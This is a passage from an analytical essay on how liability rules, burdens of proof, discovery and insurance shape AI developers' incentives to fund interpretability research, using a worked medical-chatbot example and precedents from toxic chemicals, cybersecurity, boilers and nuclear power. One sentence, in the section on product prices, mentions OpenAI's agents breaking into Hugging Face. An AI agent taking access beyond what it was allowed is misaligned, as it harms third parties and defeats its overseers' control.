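In another version, the court judges the developer as if it had done the research, whatever the research would have cost. A developer that doesn't know about the flaw then owes $50 million whenever the flaw exists, so knowing whether it exists is worth $7 million, the same as under strict liability.

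This second version can give companies too much incentive to fund research. Suppose that retraining still leaves a one-in-ten chance of the $50 million harm, or $5 million on average. With the research, the expected cost to society is 0.2 × ($15 million + $5 million) = $4 million, so the research saves $6 million. A strictly liable developer saves the same amount. Under the fault rule, however, a developer that retrains has been careful and does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so its expected cost is $3 million and it saves $7 million. It would buy research costing $6.5 million, at a net loss to society. Kaplow and Shavell likewise find that the demand for advice about liability is excessive under negligence.

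Courts could avoid both problems by taking the cost of research into account. They could hold a developer to the precautions an informed developer would take only if the research was worth its cost, or they could treat failing to do worthwhile research as careless in itself. With imperfect retraining, they would expect the developer to buy the research for $5 million but not for $6.5 million. Shavell finds that both versions give the right incentive.

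Real courts often ask what a defendant knew or should have known, so they do not simply excuse ignorance. But it is hard to decide how much a developer should have known about the inside of a model. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, points out that the negligence rule fails to control behaviour that is hard to include in the standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. A judge would have to decide how many interpretability researchers a careful company employs and what they should study. It is much easier to check whether the company ran the usual tests. If courts checked only that, a developer that had run the tests would gain no further legal protection from interpretability, and anything it discovered might oblige it to spend more.

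A strictly liable developer benefits from good research by having fewer accidents to pay for, without having to persuade a court that the research was adequate. So if strict liability replaces the kind of fault liability courts are likely to apply, the prevention value of interpretability probably rises, which counts against the third premise.

### Who has to prove what

To compare rules about proof, suppose that users of the same chatbot must prove the mechanism behind the harm to win their case. They succeed 10% of the time without the developer's own research, and 80% of the time if that research reaches the court.

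Alternatively, suppose courts presume that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm. Users injured by the flaw then win, but courts also attribute to the chatbot $5 million of harm it did not cause. If the presumption is rebuttable, the developer can use a mechanistic explanation to defeat half of these unrelated claims.

| Rule | Expected cost without the research | Expected cost with the research | What knowing is worth |
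|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.2 × $50m = $10m | 0.2 × $15m = $3m | $7m |
| Fault liability, judged on what the developer knew | $0 | 0.2 × $15m = $3m | −$3m |
| Claimant must prove the mechanism, research stays private | 0.2 × 0.1 × $50m = $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Claimant must prove the mechanism, research reaches court | $1m | 0.2 × $15m = $3m | −$2m |
| Rebuttable presumption | $10m + $5m = $15m | $3m + $2.5m = $5.5m | $9.5m |
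| Presumption without rebuttal | $10m + $5m = $15m | $3m + $5m = $8m | $7m |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | The premium | The premium | $0 |

#### If the claimant must explain

When users must prove the mechanism, the developer has little reason to fix the flaw even if it knows about it. Leaving the flaw in place costs 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million in expected damages, while retraining costs $15 million. The research is worth nothing to the developer because it doesn't change what the developer does.

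If the findings reach court, leaving a known flaw in place costs the developer 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million, so it retrains. It now expects to spend $3 million instead of $1 million. Users gain $9 million, because they avoid $10 million in injuries but give up $1 million in damages. Society is still $7 million better off, but the developer is $2 million worse off, so it would rather not look for flaws.

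Compared with this baseline, strict liability raises the value of understanding in the example from zero or less to $7 million, so the argument fails there. A less strict rule can also have some effect. The developer prefers to fix a known flaw once users have more than a 30% chance of winning, because retraining costs 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million. If users won half the time and the findings stayed private, the research would be worth 0.5 × $10 million − $3 million = $2 million.

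Shavell describes a similar problem with proof of causation. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not to have caused the harm. A company that expects this probability to always stay below 50% expects to pay nothing, so it has no motive to reduce the risk. For example, a chatbot might be responsible for 40% of the cases in which its users ignored a certain symptom, with no way to tell which cases those were. Some courts have responded to similar problems by making companies pay in proportion to the probability that they were responsible. Under that rule, the chatbot's developer would pay 40% of the harm in every case and would have a reason to reduce that share, even though nobody could explain any single case.

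Another remedy is to increase the damages. Shavell shows that if a company pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes, damages of ten times the harm restore the right incentive. In the example, that would mean damages of $500 million for $50 million of harm, which many developers could not pay.

#### If the developer must explain

Under the rebuttable presumption, the $9.5 million is made up of $7 million in prevention value and $2.5 million in evidence value. If courts stop accepting explanations as a rebuttal, the evidence value disappears and the prevention value stays the same. Both premises hold in this comparison, because explanations lose value as evidence and nothing makes up for the loss.

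The research loses more value if the switch is from the developer-must-explain baseline. Suppose the research lets the developer defeat all the unrelated claims by showing that the chatbot was not responsible. The developer pays $15 million without the research and $3 million with it, so the research is worth $12 million. Switching to ordinary strict liability, under which the unrelated claims fail for lack of proof, reduces that value to $7 million.

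But a rule can make explanations valuable without making anyone safer. Suppose any accurate explanation defeats a claim, even an explanation that shows the chatbot was flawed. An informed developer would then explain the flaw, pay nothing and not retrain the chatbot. The research would be worth $15 million to the developer, more than under any other rule here, but the expected harm to users would still be $10 million. How much a developer spends on interpretability is therefore a poor measure of whether a liability rule works.

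Shavell argues that people spend too much on evidence about the size of a loss. Each side will pay up to a dollar to move the damages by a dollar in its favour, even when the result doesn't change how carefully anyone behaves. The same can happen with explanations. When the developer uses one to defeat $2.5 million of claims, it gains that amount at the claimants' expense.

Defeating mistaken claims still has some social value. Shavell finds that companies held strictly liable for harm they did not cause may take excessive care or give up a useful activity. Suppose the chatbot would earn only $4 million before these costs, and the developer has learned from the research that it is sound. Under the rebuttable presumption, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million for unrelated claims, so it releases the chatbot. If courts accepted no rebuttal, the developer would expect to pay $5 million and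 would not release the chatbot. A flawed chatbot would not be worth retraining for $15 million either, so a developer that foresaw this would have no reason to pay for the research.

Interpretability can also have a less useful kind of evidence value. Kaplow and Shavell find that companies demand too much advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make, under both strict liability and negligence. A developer might similarly pay for interpretability to learn which explanations judges find convincing. This would increase the research budget but would not necessarily help the developer find flaws.

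Insurance removes the incentive in the last row because the developer pays the same premium whatever it learns. A premium that fell with the risk could restore the incentive, although Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may prefer to insure and stay ignorant.

### Adding a cheap test

So far the developer has had to either fund interpretability or not know whether the chatbot has the flaw, but in practice it would test the chatbot. Suppose it has a free test that catches the flaw four times in five and never raises a false alarm.

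Under strict liability, the test catches a flaw in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases, and the developer spends an average of 0.16 × $15 million = $2.4 million on retraining. The test misses a flaw in another 4% of cases, which leads to an average of 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million in damages. Interpretability would reduce the total from $4.4 million to $3 million, so it adds only $1.4 million to what the test saves. The free test provides $5.6 million of the $7 million that the developer could save.

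Interpretability would be worth more if the test were worse. If the test caught the flaw only half the time, the developer would expect to pay 0.1 × $15 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $6.5 million, and interpretability would be worth $3.5 million. The prevention value of interpretability therefore comes mainly from flaws that ordinary tests are bad at finding.

With the better test, a larger share of interpretability's value depends on whether explanations can rebut the presumption. Suppose that test records do not rebut it but a mechanistic explanation still defeats half of the unrelated claims. The developer then pays $4.4 million + $5 million = $9.4 million without interpretability and $5.5 million with it. Interpretability is worth $3.9 million, of which $2.5 million is evidence value. If courts stopped accepting explanations, its value would fall by almost two-thirds, to $1.4 million.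 Without the test, the same change reduced its value by about a quarter, from $9.5 million to $7 million.

This is the most favourable case for the argument. When tests already prevent most accidents, much of interpretability's legal value may come from the evidence it provides. But this depends on courts treating explanations as better evidence than test records. If developers could defeat the same claims with test records, interpretability would be worth $1.4 million whether or not courts accepted explanations. Under the European directive, the best rebuttals will often rely on evidence from outside the model, so the lower figure seems more realistic.

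### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call the alternative the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's model, a company whose assets y are smaller than the damage can lose only y. Under strict liability it minimises

x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)d, and takes too little care. (This is the simpler version of his formula, which ignores the fact that money spent on care is no longer available to pay damages.)

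If the chatbot's developer has only $20 million, it expects to lose 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million without the research and $3 million with it, so the research is worth $1 million instead of $7 million. If the developer has less than $15 million, the research is worth nothing, because the developer would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for retraining. The problem is worst for the largest harms, because a developer with $20 million has no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $50 million one if the two are equally likely and cost the same to prevent.

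Shavell finds that fault liability is somewhat better in this respect. A company that takes due care escapes liability, so it may take due care even if its assets fall a little short of the possible damage. Another solution is to hold a richer company liable if it has some control over the risk. The European directive can make a large developer liable in this way when a small company builds a health app on its model.

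The example also assumes that courts do not make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected three out of ten valid claims under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million without the research. It would still retrain if it found the flaw, so the research would be worth $4 million.

Courts' mistakes can have the opposite effect under fault liability. Shavell shows that when courts misjudge how careful companies have been, companies may take more care than they need to, to leave a margin for error. A developer might fund an interpretability team partly for this reason. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle expect legal errors to reduce what information is worth to a company. These views are compatible if the developer mainly funds research that looks good to a court, because it may learn little about the risk from such research.

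Explanations can be wrong too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume perfect information and note that its value will be lower if it is noisy. In the example, the loss can be large. Suppose that the interpretability method misses the flaw one time in five and raises a false alarm for one sound chatbot in ten. Under strict liability and without the free test, the developer expects to pay:

- 0.16 × $15 million = $2.4 million to fix flaws that the method finds
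- 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million for flaws that it misses
- 0.08 × $15 million = $1.2 million to retrain sound chatbots after false alarms

The total is $5.6 million, so the method is worth $4.4 million.

If the developer also has the original free test, the same method may be worth nothing. Only 4% of chatbots have a flaw that the test misses, while 80% are sound. If the method's mistakes are unrelated to the test's, it raises an alarm on both flawed chatbots that the test missed (0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2% of all chatbots) and sound ones (0.8 × 0.1 = 8%). An alarm after a clean test therefore means only a 29% chance of a real flaw, or about $14.3 million of expected harm. Retraining costs $15 million, so the developer ignores the alarm. An interpretability method must be quite reliable to improve on good tests.

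A wrong explanation might still help the developer in court if the judge believes it. It would then have evidence value but no prevention value, and it may stop the developer from looking for the real cause.

The example also ignores the chatbot's price, which can give a developer a reason to make it safer even without liability. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, start with buyers who can see how careful a company has been. These buyers pay less for a dangerous product, so the company takes care even if it can never be sued. If the chatbot's users could judge its safety this well, the research would be worth $7 million through the price alone. Liability would add some incentive, because the company would want to avoid litigation costs, but it would not be needed to make the company careful.

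Most people who ask a chatbot for medical advice cannot judge its safety in this way. Shavell considers buyers who know the average risk of a product but cannot tell one company's product from another's. Without liability, a company could not charge these buyers more for taking more care, so it would take none. A large hospital that tests chatbots before buying one may be able to reward a safer developer, but an ordinary user probably cannot. Prices also give a developer little reason to protect people who are not its customers, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

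Finally, the example has only one developer. If the same research could find similar flaws in four competitors' chatbots, it would save the five companies $35 million under strict liability, but the developer that paid for it would save only $7 million unless it could charge the others. If the research cost $10 million, no company would fund it alone, and each might hope that another would publish the findings.

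## When knowing more makes a company easier to sue

In the medical chatbot example, learning about the flaw left the developer $2 million worse off when users had to prove the mechanism and the developer's findings could be used in court. If real companies face the same choice, making injured people prove more will discourage research, and a rule that ignores what the company knew may encourage it. Legal shortcuts would then have the opposite effect to the one their critics predict. The fullest evidence on how companies respond comes from the chemical industry.

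### Why chemical makers did not test

Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American courts made ignorance the rational choice for makers of toxic products. She distinguishes uncertainty that no feasible experiment could resolve from uncertainty that remains only because nobody has paid for a test. For example, researchers would have to keep six million rodents for up to two years to show with 95% confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. But one or two short laboratory tests can give a first indication of whether a chemical is dangerous.

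Courts make the injured person bear both kinds of uncertainty. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must present research showing that the chemical can cause it. Few claimants can pay for such research, and by 1987 the US government had run animal cancer studies on only 308 substances. Unless the manufacturer does the research, there is usually none, and the claim fails. A manufacturer that studies its chemical and finds a risk therefore gives claimants evidence they would otherwise lack.

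Some states protect manufacturers whose research was state of the art, but Wagner thinks this defence is too unreliable to change manufacturers' incentives. Claimants can often choose to sue in a state that rejects it, and a company whose testing falls slightly short loses the defence and has its own bad results used against it. Courts also recognise a duty to test, but a claimant can't win damages for a breach of that duty without proving that the product caused the harm, and the test the company didn't run may have been the only way to prove it.

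Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It estimated that 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals were on the market. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of them, and not enough for a full health assessment of any. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reports similar gaps for the most important chemicals in American commerce. Wagner also examined 43 little-studied chemicals herself and found that patents typically mentioned a chemical between ten and a thousand times as often as researchers had studied its toxicity. That comparison is crude, because a patent can mention a chemical in passing, while a toxicity study takes months or years.

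These figures show that liability did not get the chemicals tested. They are weaker evidence that liability was why companies avoided testing, because Wagner also notes that tests were expensive, customers did not reward them, and competitors could use the results for free. The Council found that only 25% of drug ingredients and 38% of pesticide ingredients lacked any toxicity information. Makers of these ingredients generally needed regulators' approval to sell them. Drug makers faced much the same rules on causation as other companies, so regulation probably explains most of the difference.

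Wagner's argument also shows a weakness in the case for strict liability. She criticises Shavell for assuming that injured people can get evidence from sources other than the manufacturer. Strict liability still requires proof of causation, and if only the manufacturer can supply it, the manufacturer benefits from not investigating whether its product causes harm. The chatbot developer's research was worth $7 million under strict liability because users could prove their claims with chat logs and medical evidence. Without such evidence, the value of the research could be zero or negative.

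She proposes a rebuttable presumption of causation. If a manufacturer had not published minimal safety tests, a claimant would only need to show exposure to the product and a serious harm that the product could plausibly have caused, and the manufacturer would have to disprove causation. Minimal testing would return the burden of proof to the claimant. A company whose comprehensive tests showed a low risk would be immune even if later research proved the product harmful. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

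A legal shortcut of this kind would encourage research only up to a point. A manufacturer whose first tests looked bad would have little legal reason to run more, since the claimant would again have to prove causation. Wagner accepts this weakness because she thinks companies need a clear rule about which tests to run. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she goes further and proposes liability rules that would make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy".

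### From chemicals to chatbots

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm, but ordinary people are bad at foreseeing what AI systems will do. They expect a system that sounds human to reason like a person, when it may have learned something quite different. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow. Developers could find such problems before release, but Rane argues that they have the least incentive to look, because a harm that nobody foresaw is harder to blame on them.

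Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed analyses of how its model behaves and fails, with data and code that others can check. It could also let independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its real uses.

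This would probably increase spending on testing more than spending on interpretability. Most of the evidence that Rane would accept in rebuttal concerns behaviour, which a developer can test without examining the model's internals. Rane describes interpretability methods as the best tools for looking inside models, but also as immature. One early technique was meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision, but researchers found that it produced similar pictures for untrained models.

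Rane also claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, but this overlooks their system cards. Winters's lawyers cite one of those cards against OpenAI, so publishing tests can help claimants as well as developers. Rane's presumptions would encourage publication only if their protection outweighed the added risk of being sued. Rane suggests safe harbours to shield developers that share safety information, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

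The comparison with chemicals has limits. Wagner restricts her argument to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. When a product injures someone immediately, or causes a rare disease with few other known causes, the victim can usually prove causation without the manufacturer's research. Winters's case falls between these extremes. Immobility is only one of several causes of blood clots, but his logs record exactly what ChatGPT told him and when. Outsiders can also test a chatbot much more cheaply than a chemical.

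Ignorance protects a developer better when the harm is gradual or visible only in statistics. If a chatbot slowly made some users more isolated, no single conversation would prove it, and many of the users who became isolated would have done so without the chatbot. The developer could compare millions of accounts and might find the cause inside the model, but a claimant could do neither. The incentive Wagner describes would then be strong.

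### How internal findings reach a court

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A claimant might obtain an interpretability team's reports and its correspondence with managers. In Europe, the product liability directive gives claimants a narrower right to disclosure.

Such documents matter most when the legal outcome depends on what a company knew. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, which includes consciously disregarding people's safety. This applies in strict liability cases too, so a company's knowledge may increase the damages it has to pay even when its liability doesn't depend on that knowledge.

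A developer that fixes the flaws it finds has little to fear from this. The danger comes from findings it does not act on, and interpretability may produce many of those. In the earlier example with imperfect methods, an alarm after a clean test meant only a 29% chance of a real flaw, so the developer sensibly ignored it. Suppose ignoring an alarm adds $20 million in punitive damages if the flaw is real. Ignoring the alarm now has an expected cost of 0.29 × $70 million, or about $20 million, so the developer spends $15 million on retraining instead. That retraining is usually unnecessary. The method, which was worth nothing to the developer before, now makes it about $80,000 worse off on average, even before the cost of the research.

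#### Investigating through lawyers

A company can try to keep an investigation out of discovery by having its lawyers run it. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including communications with experts the lawyers hire to help them advise the company. Work-product immunity generally protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

Companies hit by cyberattacks have relied heavily on attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Milch (2021), in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, describes the case of Guo Wengui, a Chinese asylum seeker who sued his law firm, Clark Hill. Hackers had broken into the firm's systems in 2017, and someone had put his personal information online. Guo demanded the report of the experts who had investigated the attack. Clark Hill claimed that both protections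 covered it, but the court ordered the firm to hand it over. Dissent (2025), in *Privilege Under Pressure*, summarises advice from two lawyers who count this among several rulings that have narrowed the protection. They tell companies to assume that their communications with investigators will not be privileged.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how companies and their lawyers respond to this risk. Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Because people were uncomfortable being recorded, one researcher took notes instead. The researchers later sent participants a summary to correct.

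None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers blamed court decisions, especially a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One hand over its investigators' report. One said about three-quarters of his investigations had produced a written report before that ruling, compared with at most a quarter now.

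Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another wanted no written recommendations, because a client might adopt three out of nine and later suffer an attack that one of the other six would have prevented. Investigators were more likely to write a report when the company had good security and the attack had succeeded anyway.

This made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when relaying it, and one pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses over the phone. Technical staff also had no document to show managers when asking for money to fix the problem. A mechanistic explanation of a model's output would be at least as hard to pass on by word of mouth.

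But the interviews give less support to the idea that fear of lawsuits stops companies from investigating in the first place. Courts rarely protect security assessments that a company commissions before an attack, so if this fear deterred companies, they should avoid these assessments most. Some lawyers worried about the lack of protection, and some had alarming findings toned down or left in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought the deterrent was "more theoretical rather than real", because preventing attacks was worth much more than avoiding an embarrassing document.

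Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They also did not interview companies' own general counsel, who might know about assessments that a company decided not to commission. Still, the findings suggest how companies might treat interpretability research. Research before a model's release resembles the security assessments because its main purpose is to improve the product, so fear of legal discovery may change how researchers write more than how much they study. After an injury, a developer is more likely to restrict the investigation to a few people and keep the results off paper. This preserves some of the investigation's value to the company as evidence but makes it less useful for preventing other injuries.

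Insurers might give companies a reason to investigate despite this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving AI. Companies will resist if they expect the next claimant to obtain the report.

### What the development-risk defence rewards

The European development-risk defence helps a company when the whole field knows little. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant to the defence, so a company gains nothing by knowing less than everyone else.

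The chatbot with the hidden flaw shows how this affects the value of research. Suppose that ordinary tests cannot find the flaw, and let p be the probability that a court accepts the defence if the developer has not done the research. Without the research, the developer expects to pay 10(1 − p) million dollars in damages. With it, the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have found what its own staff found, so it retrains the chatbot if the flaw is there, at an average cost of $3 million. In millions of dollars,

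value of the research = 10(1 − p) − 3

The research is worth the full $7 million if the defence never works, and $4 million if it works 30% of the time. The developer is better off not knowing only if it expects the defence to succeed more than 70% of the time. That success rate seems optimistic for a defence the manufacturer must prove, although a higher retraining cost would lower the threshold.

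Now suppose a university publishes a method that finds the flaw. Every developer with a similar chatbot loses the defence, whether or not it uses the method. With p at 30%, each developer expects to pay $10 million if it ignores the method and $3 million if it uses it, so using the method is worth $7 million. Before publication, the same knowledge was worth $4 million. Better public interpretability narrows the defence for everyone, but in this case it also gives every developer a stronger reason to look inside its models.

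If researchers can find a flaw but nobody can fix it, however, a developer that keeps selling the chatbot pays $10 million on average instead of $7 million and gains nothing from the new method. It could withdraw the chatbot, but if the product is very profitable, it may prefer that nobody had published the method. Developers therefore have more reason to welcome research that helps them correct models than research that only finds their flaws.

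Whether a finding is public can also matter. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the older product liability directive, the European Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's Advocate General gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that nobody outside the region reads. A developer's secret research may be even less accessible to its competitors. Keeping a method secret may therefore preserve the competitors' defence, though probably not the developer's own if the findings come out in court. Publishing the method helps competitors make safer models but also exposes those that do nothing to liability.

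The narrowing will often be small. A method that works on a small research model may fail on a commercial chatbot, and the manufacturer can argue that the method would not have revealed the flaw. A developer that releases a model for download and cannot update it may also be able to rely on what researchers knew at the time of release, unlike one that runs a chatbot on its own servers.

Companies could also try to keep the defence broad by attacking the research. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. An AI developer might similarly pay experts to show that a published interpretability method is unreliable. Some of the criticism might be correct, and the money would in a sense be spent on understanding models, but the company would be spending it to win cases.

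### What ignorance costs a company

Deliberate ignorance can itself be negligent. In 1970 a California appeal court held that a manufacturer had breached its duty to test because it had not checked the walls of tubing for heart catheters. Wagner shows that this duty does little for people who cannot prove that a product caused their injury, but many people injured by a chatbot's advice will have logs of the conversation. Once they can connect the advice to their injury, they can ask why the developer did not test for such advice. They will find it harder to argue that a careful developer would have examined the model's internals, unless other developers routinely do so.

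Juries may punish a failure to test even when the evidence of causation is weak. In 1991 a Texas jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages against Merrell Dow over claims that its morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused birth defects. A later survey of several jurors found that they had spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. Wagner takes this as a sign that juries refuse to let companies profit from ignorance. The judge reduced the punitive damages, and in 1997 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the whole award because the evidence did not show that the drug had caused the defects. Later research has not shown that it does. So a company that skips research may lose before a jury over a harm it did not cause, then spend years on an appeal that better studies could have prevented.

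Courts sometimes relax the causation rule for similar reasons. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), people living near a Missouri chemical plant could not show which substances they had breathed in, or how much, because the company had not monitored its emissions as regulators required. The court excused the gap in their evidence because the company had created it. A court might do the same if an AI developer failed to keep legally required logs. It is less likely to do so if the developer merely never studied its model, since no general rule requires developers to.

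Under the European directive, not knowing how its model works may hurt a developer more directly. If the developer has no explanation to disclose, the injured person may find it easier to invoke the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. A developer that never investigated can then respond only with its test records and the user's medical history. If the court lets the claimant's experts examine a copy of the model, they may be the only people in the courtroom who can say what happened inside it.

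## What insurers pay to know

A developer that finds a flaw in its model may have to tell an insurer about it long before anyone sues. Applications for liability insurance commonly ask whether the company knows of anything that could lead to a claim, and the insurer can often refuse to pay if the company hid what it knew. Reporting a flaw can therefore raise the developer's premium or leave it without cover. Favorable findings could lower the premium, but only if the insurer believes them.

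### Why an insured company may prefer not to know

Bajtelsmit and Thistle model this choice for risk-averse companies, which would pay extra to avoid an uncertain cost. Insurers in the model compete and charge each company its expected losses. They can see how much care a company takes and whether it has investigated its risk. Information has no value to a company that pays a flat premium, but it can have negative value in this model, where the premium depends on the risk.

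A company that insures in ignorance pays a price based on the average risk, and it knows what that price is. If it investigates first, it will pay less if its activity turns out to be safe and more if it turns out to be dangerous. It cannot know the result beforehand, so the investigation is a gamble, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call classification risk. On the other hand, an informed company wastes less money on the wrong level of care. Under strict liability, information has negative value to the company if

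saving from better care < cost of classification risk

where the cost of classification risk is the most the company would pay to avoid the gamble.

Suppose, for example, that the medical chatbot again has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of harm, but that retraining costs $45 million instead of $15 million. The developer is worth $60 million and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to represent risk aversion.

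If the developer buys insurance without investigating, it pays a $10 million premium and has $50 million left for certain. If it investigates first, it has an 80% chance of keeping its $60 million and a 20% chance of finding the flaw and paying $45 million for retraining, which leaves it with $15 million. Retraining is cheaper than insurance in that case, because an insurer would charge $50 million to cover a chatbot it knew to be flawed. Investigating leaves the developer with $51 million on average, $1 million more than if it hadn't investigated. But this developer values that gamble the same as $45.5 million for certain, so investigating makes it $4.5 million worse off.

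Without insurance or the research, the same developer would face a 20% chance of losing $50 million. It would value that position the same as having $42 million for certain, so the research would be worth $3.5 million to it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that information always has positive value to an uninsured company under strict liability. Insurance can make that value negative because it protects the company from the accident but not from learning that an accident is likely.

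How much insurance discourages research depends on the cost of the repair and the wealth of the company. If retraining cost $15 million, the research would be worth $6.6 million to the insured developer, close to the $7 million it is worth to a company that cares only about averages. A developer worth many billions has little reason to fear a $45 million bill. So insurance should discourage research mainly at small developers, or where the flaw would be ruinously expensive to fix.

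#### A policy that removes the gamble

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also show that a different policy solves the problem. Every company that investigates pays the same premium, and the insurer gives a rebate to those that discover they need to take extra care. In the example, the developer would pay $9 million and the insurer would reimburse the $45 million if the chatbot needed retraining. The insurer breaks even, because 0.2 × $45 million = $9 million. The developer has $51 million left whatever it finds, so the research is worth $1 million.

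Product recall insurance works similarly, since it pays part of the cost of withdrawing a dangerous product. But the developer must sign the contract before doing the research and keep to it afterwards. A developer that learned its chatbot was sound would want to switch to a cheaper insurer, leaving the first insurer with the flawed chatbots. Most liability policies last only a year, which makes switching easy.

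#### When insurers cannot see who has investigated

A developer could also study its model, find a flaw and apply for insurance as if it had never looked. Insurers that expect this cannot safely offer companies that haven't studied their models a price based on the average risk, because companies that have found flaws would take it too. They can instead offer a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price, and companies that know they are safe will tend to choose partial cover. In earlier work on negligence, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information about its own risk then has positive value to a company, roughly because insurers no longer give uninformed companies special terms.

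They are less optimistic in their later article, where they expect hidden knowledge to reduce the value of information. They do not analyze this case under strict liability, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. The duty to answer insurance application questions truthfully makes it risky for a developer that has found a flaw to pretend ignorance, but it does not require developers to look for flaws.

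All these results assume that companies can buy full cover at a fair price. Real policies have deductibles and upper limits, so companies still bear part of the loss and have more reason to learn about it. Even so, insurance can remove most of the financial threat. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies showing that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had to pay claims personally in only 13 cases in 25 years.

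### Whether insurers make companies safer

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take a more favourable view of insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that insurers often act as private safety regulators. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless companies more, inspect them, advise them or refuse to cover them. Courts, by contrast, act only after the harm and through expensive lawsuits, according to Trout's summary of their argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).

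Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Insurance itself encourages carelessness, and they think insurers' usual tools reduce this without eliminating it. Trout gives several reasons, including the cost of monitoring and the limits of statistical models. Safety research is especially hard for insurers to fund because their competitors benefit from it too. If one insurer paid to find out why medical chatbots give false reassurance, its rivals could use the findings and charge less because they had no research to pay for. A customer could also take the insurer's advice and move to a cheaper rival, and bad advice might expose the insurer to lawsuits.

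Boilers, nuclear plants and computer networks suggest when insurers overcome these obstacles.

#### Boilers

Steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, bad workmanship and faulty safety valves, and a factory owner who ignored them could lose his cover.

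Boiler insurance is probably the best example for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. The inspectors could see the defects, the defects made explosions more likely, and repairing a valve cost much less than replacing a factory. But the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had already run federally funded experiments in the 1830s on why boilers explode, including tests of popular theories about explosive gases forming inside them, so the insurer did not have to start with that question. It mainly paid people to look for flaws that engineers already understood. Interpretability researchers are still trying to understand many of the flaws that matter in a language model.

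#### Nuclear power

American nuclear insurers have gone further because accidents are too rare for them to rely on past claims. Trout reports that they model how an accident could develop and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on the plants' liability insurance, so no rival insurer can benefit from its work. It shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants. Trout and colleagues add that engineering safety reports can change a nuclear premium by up to about 40%.

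The plants' owners also insure each other through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case, it told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's top executives had ignored warnings, which led to the executives' dismissal.

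Here insurers do pay for a kind of mechanistic understanding, which makes this the most encouraging precedent for interpretability. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to behave similarly, because they would have to pool their money and so would not compete. However, his argument assumes that the law requires this insurance, which it currently does not. Nuclear insurers also had an easier job, because engineers designed the reactors and could trace how a failed pump would lead to overheating, whereas nobody designed a chatbot's internal computations in that way. Much of what the institute inspects is how people run the plants, and an AI insurer could examine the equivalent at an AI company without interpretability.

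#### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, like AI insurers, compete with each other and cover thousands of different companies. At first they relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly and soon went out of date. Many now scan a customer's systems from outside, sometimes in minutes, and warn the customer about weaknesses during the year. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers commonly give discounts of up to 25% to companies with very good security, including multi-factor authentication, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and reliable backups.

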